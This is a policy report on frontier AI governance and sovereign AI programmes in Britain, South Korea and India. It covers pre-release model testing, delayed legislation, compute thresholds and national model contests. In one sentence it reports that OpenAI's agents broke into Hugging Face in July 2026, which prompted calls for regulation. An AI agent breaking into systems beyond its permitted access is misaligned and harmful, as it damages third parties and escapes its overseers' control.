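The institute's access to models was patchy in the early years. Computer Weekly wrote in 2024 that a Commons committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release. Access later improved. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs that the institute had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before the company deployed it. In a Commons debate the following month, a minister attributed the early access to developers' respect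 for the institute.

Although the institute was respected, Anthropic left it out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 that September, the first time it had done so with a new model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Reports followed later that month that the institute wouldn't get the next models from Anthropic or OpenAI either. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. It is unclear whether the request also explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

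Britain could only negotiate, and on October 12 Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat in cabinet, announced that the institute would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the written answer *USA: Anthropic* on December 3, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore confirmed that the institute still tests the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, 2026).

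A British law would have solved only part of this problem. It could have stopped Anthropic from declining, at least if the company wanted to sell the model in Britain, but the White House could still have made its request, and a company caught between the two governments would probably have obeyed its own. Even with such a law, the institute's early access would depend on relations with Washington as well as with the companies.

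### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and didn't list an AI bill. In November Kyle said he planned to turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill that officials were drafting to cover threats to public safety from frontier AI while supporting economic growth.

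The government repeatedly delayed the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed it to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is fairly direct evidence that another country's policy delayed a safety rule, though it comes from unnamed Labour sources. A domestic dispute over copyright then added to the delay. Musicians, writers and publishers opposed a plan to let AI developers train on their work without permission, and by June 2025 Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. A year later MPs were still asking about "the promised AI Bill".

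Pressure to regulate grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough. That month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

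Shortly before that speech, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan explained why he was not acting yet. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human control (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

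John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't forbid training a model. Another lawyer pointed to the case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against the British developer Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Narayan's argument also has a bigger weakness. Britain faces risks from models that companies train abroad, and an obstacle to building models at home doesn't protect it from those risks.

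Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a stronger case on December 6. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that Britain might legislate and find it had, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He thought that making independent testing a legal duty would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. He said that much of the race was between the United States and China, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. The Press Association's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) also quotes him as saying that removing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. The Guardian reported that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator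 were created.

This differs from the race argument that American opponents of regulation make, which is about protecting a national lead. Britain has no lead, and Reynolds feared instead that foreign suppliers would leave. A country without a frontier model can thus have its own reason to keep safety rules weak. But keeping them voluntary to secure access to foreign models leaves it with little to bargain with if that access ends.

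How likely companies are to leave depends on what the law requires. A duty to hand over every model for government approval might well delay British launches, especially if it conflicted with American demands. The leading American developers still sell in the EU, which can demand access to models and impose fines, but the EU is a much larger market and they would lose more revenue by leaving it. California's transparency law is perhaps a better comparison for a modest bill, and it hasn't driven the companies out. Reynolds also exaggerated when he suggested that Britain had nobody to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

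Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee's November report identified ten gaps in the current system. Filling some would require strong powers, such as power over access to models and the ability to stop a release. Filling others, for example by making incident reporting mandatory and protecting whistleblowers, would demand little of developers and probably wouldn't lead a company to withdraw a product. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, also called for testing before release to become the norm, though not necessarily a legal requirement.

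The government may be less opposed to legal powers than Reynolds suggested. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. The clause would reportedly give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could use this power when they saw a threat, but developers would not have to submit every model. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could have some of the powers of the promised frontier law without a frontier bill. It would be difficult to enforce them against a company with no staff or sales in Britain.

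Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in summer 2026, puts more weight on international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A shared rule would answer Reynolds's objection because companies couldn't avoid it by leaving Britain. But relying on international agreement would also let a single reluctant power delay British legislation for years.

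### The case for and against a state-backed model

Interest in a British model continued after the taskforce changed purpose. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI*, asked the government to study whether it should acquire a sovereign language model for the public sector. The committee thought one could be valuable in government departments and public services. A model on secure government machines would keep sensitive records under public control, and officials could set their own ethical and security standards.

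The peers also saw good reasons for caution. They thought it too early to use language models, which were still unreliable, in critical infrastructure or the courts. They considered an off-the-shelf commercial model too risky, but thought companies were better suited than a government to the research needed to build one from scratch. They leaned towards a compromise: the state would commission a model from outside developers and run it on its own secure systems. This resembles the hybrid approaches other governments have taken, and it would not have produced a frontier model.

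The committee considered fears of human extinction exaggerated and thought the government was concentrating too much on a narrow set of extreme risks. It still recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, along with more computing power and support for start-ups, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The government has not introduced the mandatory tests or provided the national model that the committee wanted.

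Later that year Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford specialist in machine learning who had recently joined the Lords, called the plan for a bespoke national model "pointless", The Stack reported. The experience of other countries partly supports him. Singapore's team gave up training from scratch as frontier models grew, and open-weight models now let a department keep its data in the country without a national training project. Britain also has a weaker cultural reason for a national model than Singapore or Bulgaria, because English is the language AI models cover best.

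### The return of sovereign AI

National capability returned as a goal in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The government backed all of them, including twenty times more public computing power by 2030, special zones for data centres, better access to public data, and a Sovereign AI unit to help create leading British AI companies. Clifford had also advised ministers on the 2023 taskforce. In 2026 he took a global role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Onwurah called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest.

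The government also revived the shelved supercomputer. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall), Kyle's successor as technology secretary listed up to £750 million for a machine in Edinburgh and £1 billion for the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. In April 2026 the government launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and Kendall presented technology as a matter of national security in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026).

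On June 8 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced £1.1 billion for the chip industry and a strategy for sovereign computing (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750 million of the £1.1 billion is for a national AI supercomputer and British chip-making capability. This is the same amount as the sum for Edinburgh, so some of the money may not be new. The supercomputer is due in 2030, according to *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026).

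| Programme | Public money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce, 2023 | £100 million | Model infrastructure and public-sector AI as planned; testing in practice |
| AI Research Resource, after the Action Plan | £1 billion | Free computing for researchers, start-ups and other businesses |
| Sovereign AI Fund, April 2026 | £500 million, plus £60 million in October | Investment in British AI companies |
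| Sovereignty plan, June 2026 | £1.1 billion | A supercomputer and British chips |
| AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Testing, research and technical standards |

None of these programmes aims to train a frontier model. The Sovereign AI Fund buys stakes in promising companies. In the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, it also offers to become an early customer for their products. A three-month training run on 100,000 GPUs at two dollars per GPU-hour would cost about £330 million before salaries, more than half of the enlarged fund. The fund could help a British developer grow, but it can't support many companies and also keep one of them at the frontier.

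Public computers could support a larger training run than the fund could. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in the AI Research Resource, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would take under two months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 18 months to reach 10^26. The government could train a serious national model this way if it were willing to turn away hundreds of other researchers during the training.

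In September 2026, British technology executives asked for £20 billion for sovereign AI, warning that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Their companies might receive the money, but the worry about dependence is real. MPs had warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. Alwin Magimay of the consultancy PA Consulting told SC Media UK that domestic data centres and open-weight models would give businesses control over daily operations, while the most capable models stayed under foreign control.

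The October package, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), reflects that position. In the announcement, Narayan said Britain couldn't risk relying entirely on technology built overseas. The largest item was £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it.

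## South Korea: a state competition for models and a law with a high threshold

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT funds national language models and enforces the country's AI law. Since 2025 it has run a contest in which companies compete for chips and data, and the government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier model. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models. But those duties apply only to models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, at least 50 times the compute used to train the contest's first surviving models. The ministry has also suspended nearly all fines until at least January 2027.

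### Five teams, then three

In a February 2025 plan, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the ministry wrote that Korean models were still more than a year behind the best American ones and that the country had far too little computing power. The ministry thought DeepSeek's success had opened a new phase of global competition in which Korea had a chance. The contest began that June. According to Nam (2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*), its target was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

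In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest search company; the mobile operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, which belongs to a game developer; and the start-up Upstage. The ministry supports them mainly with rented GPUs and training data. After each evaluation, it drops the weakest and gives the others more GPUs. Each remaining team now gets about 1,000, which would cost around 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months, according to an official cited in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*.

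The teams had to develop their own models instead of adapting foreign ones, but they disagreed about how much they could borrow. Around New Year 2026, the head of another Korean start-up accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by China's Zhipu. He apologised after Upstage showed its training records to outsiders. Naver Cloud used parameters from Alibaba's Qwen in the part of its model that processes images, and argued that this part was a standard, replaceable component. In January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement and NC AI for its low score.

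Excluding the Qwen component did little for security, since Naver already had its own copy. The exclusion makes more sense if the contest is meant to teach Korean engineers to build every part of a model themselves.

The ministry then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, through an extra call for applicants. In August 2026, the ministry scored the four teams out of 100. The table uses the results in 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*.

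| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Korean government benchmark | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.1 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.8 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.0 |

Motif came last overall and had to leave the competition. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that it had scored 47 on the international benchmark, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But the benchmark counted for only a quarter of the total, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage added only about two and a half points to its advantage. The ministry said that Motif's technology was world-class but its model was less usable than the others. Motif objected and asked for its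 detailed scores, but did not get its place back.

Safety hardly affected the result. It was one of seven subjects in the government benchmark, along with mathematics and Korean, and the whole benchmark was worth 15 points.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research until he joined the government in 2025. Outsiders judged the competition, and there is no public evidence that he favoured his former employer. Still, the connection is a good reason to publish the scores in full.

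### From a national model to a frontier model

By September 2026 the government had spent about 200 billion won on the contest and was reconsidering it, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’* (2026). Officials said Mythos had shown how quickly frontier models were advancing. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said a developer couldn't keep up with those models on 1,000 GPUs (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*). Companies and experts had told the ministry to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among rivals.

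The government therefore plans to start a second programme in March 2027. It has set aside 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Private investors must match the public money. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hopes for a model close to China's best open ones.

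The contest will continue alongside the new programme, with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage still competing. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both programmes, because companies and public offices would probably prefer a Korean frontier model if one existed (Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae replies that many industries need a cheaper, specialised model. He is probably right, but as he wrote in a post quoted by iNews24, many Korean workplaces already use Chinese open-weight models to meet that need. The finalists will have to offer something those models don't, such as better Korean or closer support.

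### Three sets of duties

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, combining 19 separate bills. The ruling and opposition parties had agreed on it, with the aim of making Korean AI more competitive, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Much of the Act concerns support for research, training data, data centres and start-ups. Its main duties for companies depend on the type of AI:

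- **Generative AI.** Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses AI, and label what it produces. Realistic fake images, video and audio need a label that people will notice, while a machine-readable mark can be enough for other content.
- **High-impact AI.** Companies using AI for important decisions in fields such as energy, transport and finance need a risk management plan, human oversight, and a way to explain results and protect users. They must keep records for five years.
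- **High-performance AI.** Developers of models above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. They also need a system for handling safety incidents, and must send the ministry their results.

A system can belong to both of the last two groups (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). But when the Act took effect, the government believed that no service in Korea was high-impact and that no model anywhere met the criteria for high-performance AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). By that assessment, only the duties for generative AI applied to anyone at that point.

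### Does any Korean model reach the threshold?

The enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A model must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad effect on people's fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. These extra conditions may explain the government's claim that no foreign model qualified. The claim would be doubtful if compute were the only condition, since Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

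Korean models are far below the threshold. LG trained its first contest model, K-EXAONE, on 11 trillion tokens with 23 billion active parameters, or about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The figures that SK Telecom and Upstage published for their first models give about 2 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

For newer models, the number of chips gives a rough limit on training computation. A thousand of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, running for six months at 40% of their top speed, would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is 14% of the Korean threshold of 10^26, but more than the EU's 10^25. A team would need about seven times as many chips to reach the Korean threshold in the same period. The companies have some chips of their own, but it is very unlikely that any has trained a contest model on that scale.

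The frontier programme could produce the first Korean model above the threshold. Even if Vera Rubin GPUs were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them would reach 10^26 in a little over four months. The government plans to buy a stake in the developer, so the ministry might have to enforce safety duties against a company that the state partly owns. The ministry could also decide that a model only as good as China's best open ones isn't state of the art and is therefore exempt.

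### Fines and foreign providers

The law's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the grounds on which the ministry can fine a company: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying an order. The ministry therefore can't fine a developer for neglecting its duties for high-performance AI unless the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine would be roughly 0.03% of the $70 million that 10^26 FLOP of computing cost in early 2025. The power to suspend a dangerous service is a much stronger threat.

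During the grace period, the ministry is not imposing fines or opening investigations, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties still apply. In December 2025 the ministry refused requests to suspend them, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

The Act also covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market. A foreign AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any of these conditions:

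- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year;
- a fine for disobeying an order from the ministry to suspend or correct something.

The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that officials expected both companies to need one. The last condition became narrower between the November 2025 draft and the final decree. The draft covered a company as soon as the ministry asked it for information about an incident. Under the final version, described in Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the company must already have been fined. A smaller foreign provider could therefore have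 a serious incident with no one in Korea to answer for it.

### Why the ministry chose these terms

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) based the threshold on technical progress and rules abroad, comparing the EU's 10^25 with 10^26 in the United States and California. President Trump had already revoked the federal rule, so California's new law was the main American precedent.

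National competitiveness explains the ministry's choice of the higher number better than a wish to match other countries, which explains only why it considered these two numbers. The ministry said it had considered the growth of Korean industry and focused on promotion rather than regulation, and Bae called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's position among the world's top three AI powers. A threshold of 10^25 could also have applied to a contest team that used its full allocation of chips on one model. But officials have not publicly said that they chose the higher number to spare Korean models, and the first ones would have been below either threshold.

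The grace period has more to do with domestic readiness than with foreign competition. The ministry said companies needed time to prepare, and it was still writing guidelines shortly before the Act took effect. It opened a help desk and promised money for assessments and certification. It didn't say it lacked staff to enforce the Act, but a regulator with unfinished standards would have trouble defending a fine. Foreign competition may have made the government more generous, but Korean companies would have needed time to prepare anyway.

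IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry neutralised the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents that say the grace period has an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium." The criticism is fair for the fines, but it goes too far for the duties on generative AI, which change what a careful company must show its users even if nobody is fined.

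### Too heavy or too light

Start-ups complain mostly about uncertainty. The Electronic Times reported that in a survey presented at the National Assembly in January 2026, only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing to carry it out. Small companies rarely have a legal department. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for a longer grace period because the standards for high-impact AI still weren't final. The federation quoted an AI developer who worried about having to rebuild a system designed to meet provisional standards.

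ITIF objected in September 2025 that the compute threshold and labelling rules add paperwork without making companies more accountable. The objection to labelling is reasonable for simple photo editing, which one bill in the National Assembly would exempt. The objection to the threshold is weak for start-ups, since none of them is likely to train a model large enough to reach it.

Civil society groups think the Act protects too few people. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, argued that the Act mainly protects "users" such as hospitals and banks, and leaves out the patients and borrowers their systems affect. Minbyun also objected that the Act doesn't ban any use of AI. The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

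These critics have the better case on severe risks, because the strictest duties currently apply to no Korean model and the fine for disobeying an order is tiny. Some legislators agree. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between June 22 and August 3, 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). One bill, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Other bills would reduce the labelling duties or make training data easier to use, so the Assembly could tighten the rules for dangerous models and relax them for ordinary products at the same time.

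### Japan's law without penalties

Japan also funds domestic models, but it has not imposed binding safety duties on their developers. Its GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry started in February 2024, subsidises computing power for developers such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. In December 2025 Japanese media reported a larger plan to give a new company about 1 trillion yen (more than $6 billion) over five years to build a domestic model, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks among those involved.

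Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Under the Act, companies should cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. The Act has no compute threshold and no fines, though companies must still obey other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. A developer faces little risk of an AI fine in either country during Korea's grace period, but the Korean ministry can begin imposing fines without a new law.

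## India: an approval rule withdrawn and a national model programme

In March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. It dropped the demand two weeks later. Since then the ministry has paid for national language models and mostly relied on existing law to deal with AI. In mid-2026 its leaders began saying that India needed a separate AI law, but by early December they hadn't even published a consultation paper.

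### The advisory of March 1, 2024

In April 2023 the ministry had told parliament that it wasn't considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. It changed course after a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, called the answer a direct violation of India's rules for online platforms and of its criminal law. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) treats the advisory as part of closer government scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the general election, which was only weeks away.

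The text is in MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Platforms could offer "under-testing / unreliable" models to Indian users only "with explicit permission of the Government of India". They also had to:

- label such models as fallible, possibly with a pop-up notice that users must accept;
- prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the integrity of elections;
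- mark AI-made content that could serve as misinformation with a permanent identifier;
- report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

A company would have struggled to find out how to comply. The lawyer Tripathy (2024) points out in *Analysis* that India had no testing standard or recognised laboratory that could show whether a model was reliable, and that the ministry hadn't explained how to apply for permission. The legal basis was also doubtful, because an advisory in India normally explains existing law and can't create new duties, and no existing law required a licence for an AI model.

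On March 4 Chandrasekhar wrote on social media that the permission requirement was only for large platforms and "will not apply to startups". He described permission as a kind of insurance for companies against consumer lawsuits. The Wire (2024) reported that his senior colleague Ashwini Vaishnaw added that the advisory didn't cover platforms in health care or agriculture and wasn't a regulatory framework. The text of the advisory contained none of these exemptions.

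The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15. The new version dropped the requirements for permission and a report, but kept the labels, the identifiers and the duties on bias and elections. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* (2024) notes that platforms still had to comply immediately.

### What founders and investors objected to

Most critics objected to the burden on small companies. Start-ups warned that only large corporations could pay for the extra testing and wait for approval. In Inc42's *Is India Ready To Foster The GenAI Revolution?*, Rohit Agarwal, who runs the software company Portkey.AI, said AI needed better guardrails instead of "licensing-style directives". Ishan Sharma of Dubpro.AI pointed out that exempting start-ups wouldn't fully protect them. His company builds on large foreign models because it can't afford to train its own, so a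 delay for Google or OpenAI would have hurt it too.

Critics abroad made a broader complaint. Martin Casado of the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called the requirement "anti innovation" and "anti public", quoted in CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024).

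These critics mainly worried about competition between small and large companies inside India, and about officials having too much discretion. National competitiveness played only a small part in their objections, and none of them argued that requiring permission would let China or any other country get ahead. There are hints of this concern in Srinivas's remark and in a comment to Inc42 by Tanuj Bhojwani of the group People+AI, who said Western partners were delaying deals until the rules became clearer. But an investor at the Indian firm Speciale Invest said the advisory hadn't affected investors' mood at all.

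The government's own ambitions may have mattered more. On March 7, between the two advisories, the cabinet approved a large programme to support Indian AI, and many in the industry found it odd to fund AI developers while making them ask for permission. Chandrasekhar had also said that India was determined to have "our own sovereign AI" (quoted in AI Now Institute, *AI Nationalisms*, 2024). Still, no official gave these ambitions as the reason for the withdrawal, and the rule was so vague that the ministry would probably have had to rewrite it anyway. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) also attributes India's policy to conditions in its own market rather than to rules elsewhere.

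### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. MeitY runs it, so the same ministry supports Indian developers and writes the rules for them. About 44% of the budget is for computing power, 19% for a centre that supports new models, and 0.2% (₹20 crore) for "safe and trusted AI".

Private data centres buy most of the chips and offer them at agreed prices, and the government pays part of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, and the programme had about 38,000 by the end of 2025. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) puts the price to users at around ₹65 an hour (roughly 70 cents), compared with $2.50 to $3 elsewhere. In October 2026 Vaishnaw said that the government would guarantee use of GPUs for up to five years, which makes buying them less risky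 for data centres. The ministry has also proposed adding 10,000 more.

National models became a priority after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Ten days later, Vaishnaw invited companies and universities to propose Indian foundation models and said he expected one within about ten months. DeepSeek's low reported cost made this look affordable for a country with India's budget. The ministry received more than 500 proposals and chose twelve teams in three rounds:

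- In April 2025 it selected Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and gave it access to 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months.
- In May it added three more start-ups, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI.
- In September it added eight teams, including the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay. BharatGen received the largest award, about ₹989 crore, and aims to reach a trillion parameters.

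India's programme spreads support more widely than South Korea's contest does, and its teams work on different things. Gnani AI, for instance, concentrates on speech, which matters because many people in India would rather talk to a phone than type.

### The models delivered by 2026

Sarvam's first large release, in May 2025, was a 24-billion-parameter model adapted from an open-weight model by France's Mistral. Critics asked why a company chosen to build India's own model had started from someone else's. In February 2026, at the international AI summit in New Delhi, Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It published their weights the following month. Both models cover English and India's 22 official languages. BharatGen presented Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that covers the same 22 languages.

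Sarvam's own measurements put the larger model about level with open-weight models of similar size. It solved 98.6% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, against 97% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but did slightly worse than that model on a coding test. In Indian languages, it won about nine in ten comparisons with other models. Companies tend to publish the tests that suit them, and GPT-OSS-120B was six months old and much weaker than OpenAI's best closed models. But the results suggest that an Indian team can now train a competent mid-sized model, and that the extra work on Indian languages improved its performance in them.

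Sarvam's larger model uses about 10 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 7% of the EU's threshold and less than 1% of South Korea's. Sarvam's allocation of 4,096 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in six months at 40% of the chips' top speed. That would have been enough to pass the EU's threshold if the company had used all that compute to train one model.

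Yadav argues that these models don't need to beat the best American ones at difficult reasoning, because they are meant for classrooms, farms and welfare programmes, where they will serve people more comfortable in their own language than in English. That is a sensible standard for public money, but it also means that an Indian bank or software company that wants the most capable model will still buy it from abroad.

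### Guidelines based on existing law

MeitY published its AI Governance Guidelines on November 5, 2025. They set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and make recommendations in six areas, but create no new duties for developers. In December the government told the upper house of parliament that India didn't need a general AI law at that stage because regulators for individual industries could rely on existing laws, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

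A bank that uses a biased model to refuse loans, for example, still answers to the banking regulator, and a company that mishandles personal data still breaks the data-protection law. Relying on existing law works reasonably well when a company in India has caused someone identifiable harm, but poorly for a model that could help attackers break into a power grid. Existing law can punish the attackers, but it doesn't require the developer to test the model beforehand or tell the Indian government what it found.

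The guidelines leave that testing to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw had announced on the same day as the call for national models. The institute is a network of universities and research bodies tasked with studying risks, developing tests and draft standards suited to India, advising regulators, and working with similar institutes abroad. Testing in Indian languages is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The institute can't require a developer to hand over a model. Britain's institute can't either, but it has closer relations with the leading American companies.

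### The American cut-off and the promised law

The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 affected India more than most countries. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). One proposal in the debate that followed was a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. Others wanted Indian companies to use more open-weight models, including Chinese ones. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reported that the government had begun work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

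New data centres alone wouldn't give India full control over its AI. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) points out that India also depends on foreign chips and software, and Sarvam trained on Nvidia's GPUs.

The government also wanted the American models for its own defence. A few Indian organisations had received an early version of Mythos by June, and in July officials were negotiating with Anthropic and the US government for wider access. Meanwhile, India's cybersecurity agency was using other models, with about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, to look for software flaws, according to IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

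Official views on legislation changed over the same months:

- **February:** The government amended its internet rules to cover AI-generated images, audio and video. Platforms must remove such content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it.
- **April:** Officials expected a new government group on AI to push for a single legal framework that would include developers of language models, as Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported.
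- **July:** S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that the time had probably come for separate legislation (The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026)).
- **October 8:** Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He wanted a "techno-legal approach" in which industry would do much of the work, Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reported.
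- **December 6:** The paper still hadn't appeared, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

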